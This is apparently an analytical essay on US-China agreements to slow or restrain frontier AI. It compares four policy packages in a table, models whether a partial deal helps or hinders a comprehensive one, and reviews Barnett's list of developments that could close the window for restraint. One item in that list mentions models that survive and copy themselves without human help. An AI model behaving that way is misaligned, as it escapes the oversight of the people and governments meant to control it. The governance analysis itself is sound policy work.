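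Kokotajlo describes the deal, more or less, as a continuous collaboration rather than a fixed text. He compares it to the constant contact between American and Soviet staffs during the Second World War, which continued even while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. A forum post called *total research transparency would be nice* treats research transparency as the main way the parties would agree on rules. Shared information would probably prevent some disputes, but it wouldn't help if both governments understood the evidence and still disagreed about how much risk to accept.

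Another participant in the discussion objected to this openness because researchers who publish everything might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Controlling data centres would then achieve little. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but publishing research works against them. The plan's defenders replied that censorship would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks. They also asked what would happen if only the two governments knew about such an algorithm, since each could then run it without telling the other.

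A staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, prefers a variant he calls "Plan A*", in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, instead of building more data centres and holding algorithms back. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Restricting chips would be easier to verify than a limit on research and would leave fewer chips available if the race resumed. Whether it gains that much time depends on how much scarce compute slows algorithmic progress.

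Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Four packages compared

The table compares Plan A with three other packages. The release rules are those described earlier and do not limit internal use. The US-China cap applies only to single training runs. "Evidence" marks entries based on observation, "model" marks entries calculated from assumed equations or an assumed number of chips, and "judgement" marks informed opinion, including that of a plan's own authors.

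| | Shared release rules | US-China cap on single runs | Plan A | Agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on pace | Small (judgement) | Progress at about 44% of its old pace, with a range of 29–69% (model) | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 (judgement) | Close to a halt, perhaps for decades (judgement) |
| Effect on direction | More use of the best models inside companies (judgement) | More experiments, post-training and computing at the time of answering (evidence from companies that faced no cap) | More safety research and published methods, and followers catch up (judgement) | More use of existing models and narrow tools (judgement) |
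| Exposure to outsiders | Low for pace, high for open-weight models published elsewhere (judgement) | Outsiders get closer but don't overtake if they depend heavily on the leaders (model) | Moderate until other countries join (judgement) | High if a capable country stays out for long (judgement) |
| Verification needed | Little for release dates (evidence), more for honest testing (judgement) | Accounting for 92% of the computing in a country with a million H100s, for a 10^27 cap (model) | Locating about 98.5% of chips and monitoring their use (judgement) | Monitoring every cluster above 16 H100s, and researchers too (from the draft; whether it would work is judgement) |
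| Benefits forgone | Weeks or months of access to each model (judgement) | Some gains from larger models (judgement) | Gains from superintelligence until 2040, with very fast growth meanwhile (judgement) | Gains from stronger general models, and costs to industry (judgement) |
| Political feasibility | Best of the four, since both countries already have some rules on release (evidence) | Low at present (judgement) | 5–20%, by its authors' estimate (judgement) | Lower than Plan A (judgement) |

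Very few entries in the table rest on evidence, and most of those are in the column for release rules, the package that would change AI development least. The evidence for how developers would behave under a cap on single runs comes from DeepSeek, which was short of chips, and OpenAI, which changed its methods for commercial reasons. The other two packages have never existed, so their columns describe intended effects.

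The comparison also favours plans that nobody has worked out in detail. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, notes that no competing proposal has been through a public scenario of similar depth. Plan A's lack of a decision procedure is easy to notice because the rest of the plan is so detailed. Even a cap on single training runs, which looks simpler, would need someone to decide what counts as a run, who may inspect it and when to change the cap.

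The verification row probably also makes the cap look easier to verify than it is. The post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that verifying totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and serving customers, would be enough. If inspectors had to know what each job was, the cap would need much of Plan A's equipment. Kokotajlo estimates that the first set of equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that later equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These costs are low enough that money would not be the main obstacle.

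The benefits forgone depend on what people expect from AI. In Plan A's scenario, the world economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Someone who finds those numbers absurd should also expect the benefits lost to a delay to be smaller. Scher and colleagues' package would give up the most, but people could keep using current models. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, it would change society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did.

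A full halt looks harder to achieve than Plan A, mainly because companies and investors would have to give up more. Both require similar mechanisms, so a government that had already let foreign auditors into its data centres would need only a few further steps to stop development altogether.

### Would a small agreement lead to a larger one?

Almost nobody expects governments to go directly from a dialogue to Plan A or a halt. Scher and colleagues would build up to their treaty in stages, and in Plan A a hurried, crude deal comes before the mature one. The argument for starting small runs as follows:

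1. Governments will accept a limited agreement well before they will accept a comprehensive one.
2. Carrying out the limited agreement gives them things a stronger one needs, such as chip records, trained inspectors and officials who know each other.
3. As AI becomes more capable, evidence of danger makes them willing to go further.
4. When they become willing, it is still possible to enforce a stronger agreement.
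5. A limited agreement now therefore makes a comprehensive one more likely.

The first premise is well supported, since all existing arrangements between the United States and China are weaker than any proposed cap. The second is true of only some agreements. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to stop it, so a cap that required both sides to declare their chips would be a step towards a comprehensive agreement. Under a release rule, officials would learn how to test models but not where the chips are.

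The Montreal Protocol and the growing list of AI incidents support the third premise. After those incidents, both governments agreed to an emergency channel, but neither has agreed to limit training.

Critics of partial agreements reason differently:

1. A partial agreement leaves the main source of danger in place.
2. Politicians and the public nevertheless treat the problem as solved.
3. Leaders have limited time and political capital, and negotiating the partial agreement uses some of it.
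4. A stronger agreement therefore becomes less likely, while the unrestricted work continues.

The 1963 test ban is the best example for critics of partial agreements. To get the treaty through the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, which the treaty still allowed. The historian Paul Boyer dated a long period of public apathy about nuclear weapons from that year, although he also blamed the Vietnam War for drawing activists away. But the critics' argument also assumes that there would have been a better ban without the partial one. The dispute over whether to have seven inspections or three suggests that there wouldn't have been, at least not soon.

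A simple calculation shows how much depends on that missing premise. Let V be the value of a partial agreement that never grows, as a share of the value of a comprehensive one. Let p be the chance of a comprehensive agreement if governments hold out for it, and q the chance if they sign the partial one first. Holding out is worth p. Signing first is worth q + (1 − q) × V, so it is better whenever:

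V > (p − q) / (1 − q)

Suppose p is 20%, the top of the range Plan A gives. Even if signing the partial agreement removed all hope of a stronger one (q = 0), signing would be worthwhile if the partial agreement were worth more than a fifth of the comprehensive one. If signing only reduced the chance from 20% to 10%, the partial agreement would need to be worth more than about 11% of the comprehensive one. The false-assurance argument is weak against a useful partial agreement because the comprehensive one is unlikely anyway.

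The argument that a partial agreement makes a comprehensive one less likely is much stronger against agreements that achieve almost nothing. Signing a release rule worth 2% of a comprehensive agreement would be a mistake if it cut the chance of a comprehensive agreement from 10% to 7%, because the rule would have to be worth at least 3.2% to make up for that loss. The calculation also assumes that the partial agreement's value, V, isn't negative. A badly designed temporary cap could make things worse, for instance if chips piled up during the cap and development then resumed dangerously fast.

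### How long can the stronger agreement wait?

The fourth premise of the stepping-stone argument, that enforcement will still be possible later, is the one most specific to AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they wanted to. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress
- new methods that need far less compute, or that gain ability by running models for longer
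- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of models that can survive and copy themselves without human help

He considers six of the obstacles harder to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips, training distributed over small sites, and society's growing dependence on AI. He considers four reversible, including governments' refusal to accept inspections and the political influence of AI companies. Most of the political obstacles to an agreement today could therefore disappear, while the technical ones tend to be permanent.

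These ratings are his judgement, but algorithmic progress allows a rough comparison with the earlier treaties. Montreal's parties took about three years to move from a partial cut to a full phase-out, and the naval powers took eight to limit the number of cruisers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years and about 6,600-fold in eight. A model that takes 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP now would need about 7 × 10^23 after eight years, less than DeepSeek-V3 used. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, it would fall a thousandfold in three years. An AI agreement that took as long to expand as the naval one would probably come too late to rely on compute limits, unless algorithmic progress slows a great deal under a cap.

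Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. This is sensible advice, but the same uncertainty means we can't tell from his paper whether a three-year partial agreement would be safe or fatal. Someone could have made the same argument in 2023 and could make it in 2030. Waiting also has some advantages. Monitoring equipment that doesn't exist today may be ready in a few years, and another serious incident could make inspections acceptable.

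The argument is most useful for choosing between partial agreements. A cap on training runs delays dangerous models, and adding chip declarations also slows the spread of untracked hardware. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would prevent only one of the irreversible developments. By Barnett's reasoning, any agreement that allows developers to train a catastrophically dangerous model may fail to preserve the option of later restraint, even if it restricts the model's release.

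An agreement could also include a procedure for making it stricter over time. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote wouldn't work between two countries, because neither could outvote the other. The United States and China could instead agree that the cap becomes stricter on fixed dates unless both decide otherwise. Either government could then insist on the stricter cap, although the other could still leave the agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One rule he suggests would reserve 80% of a company's compute for serving customers and leave 20% for R&D. Governments could later tighten this rule by lowering the R&D share.

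Some of Barnett's recommendations would have few downsides even if no stronger agreement followed. Governments could require new chips to report their location and encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of owning chips. They could also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and require developers to report new capabilities and serious incidents. He also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are. None of these measures would stop a training run, but they would help inspectors enforcing a later cap decide where to look first.
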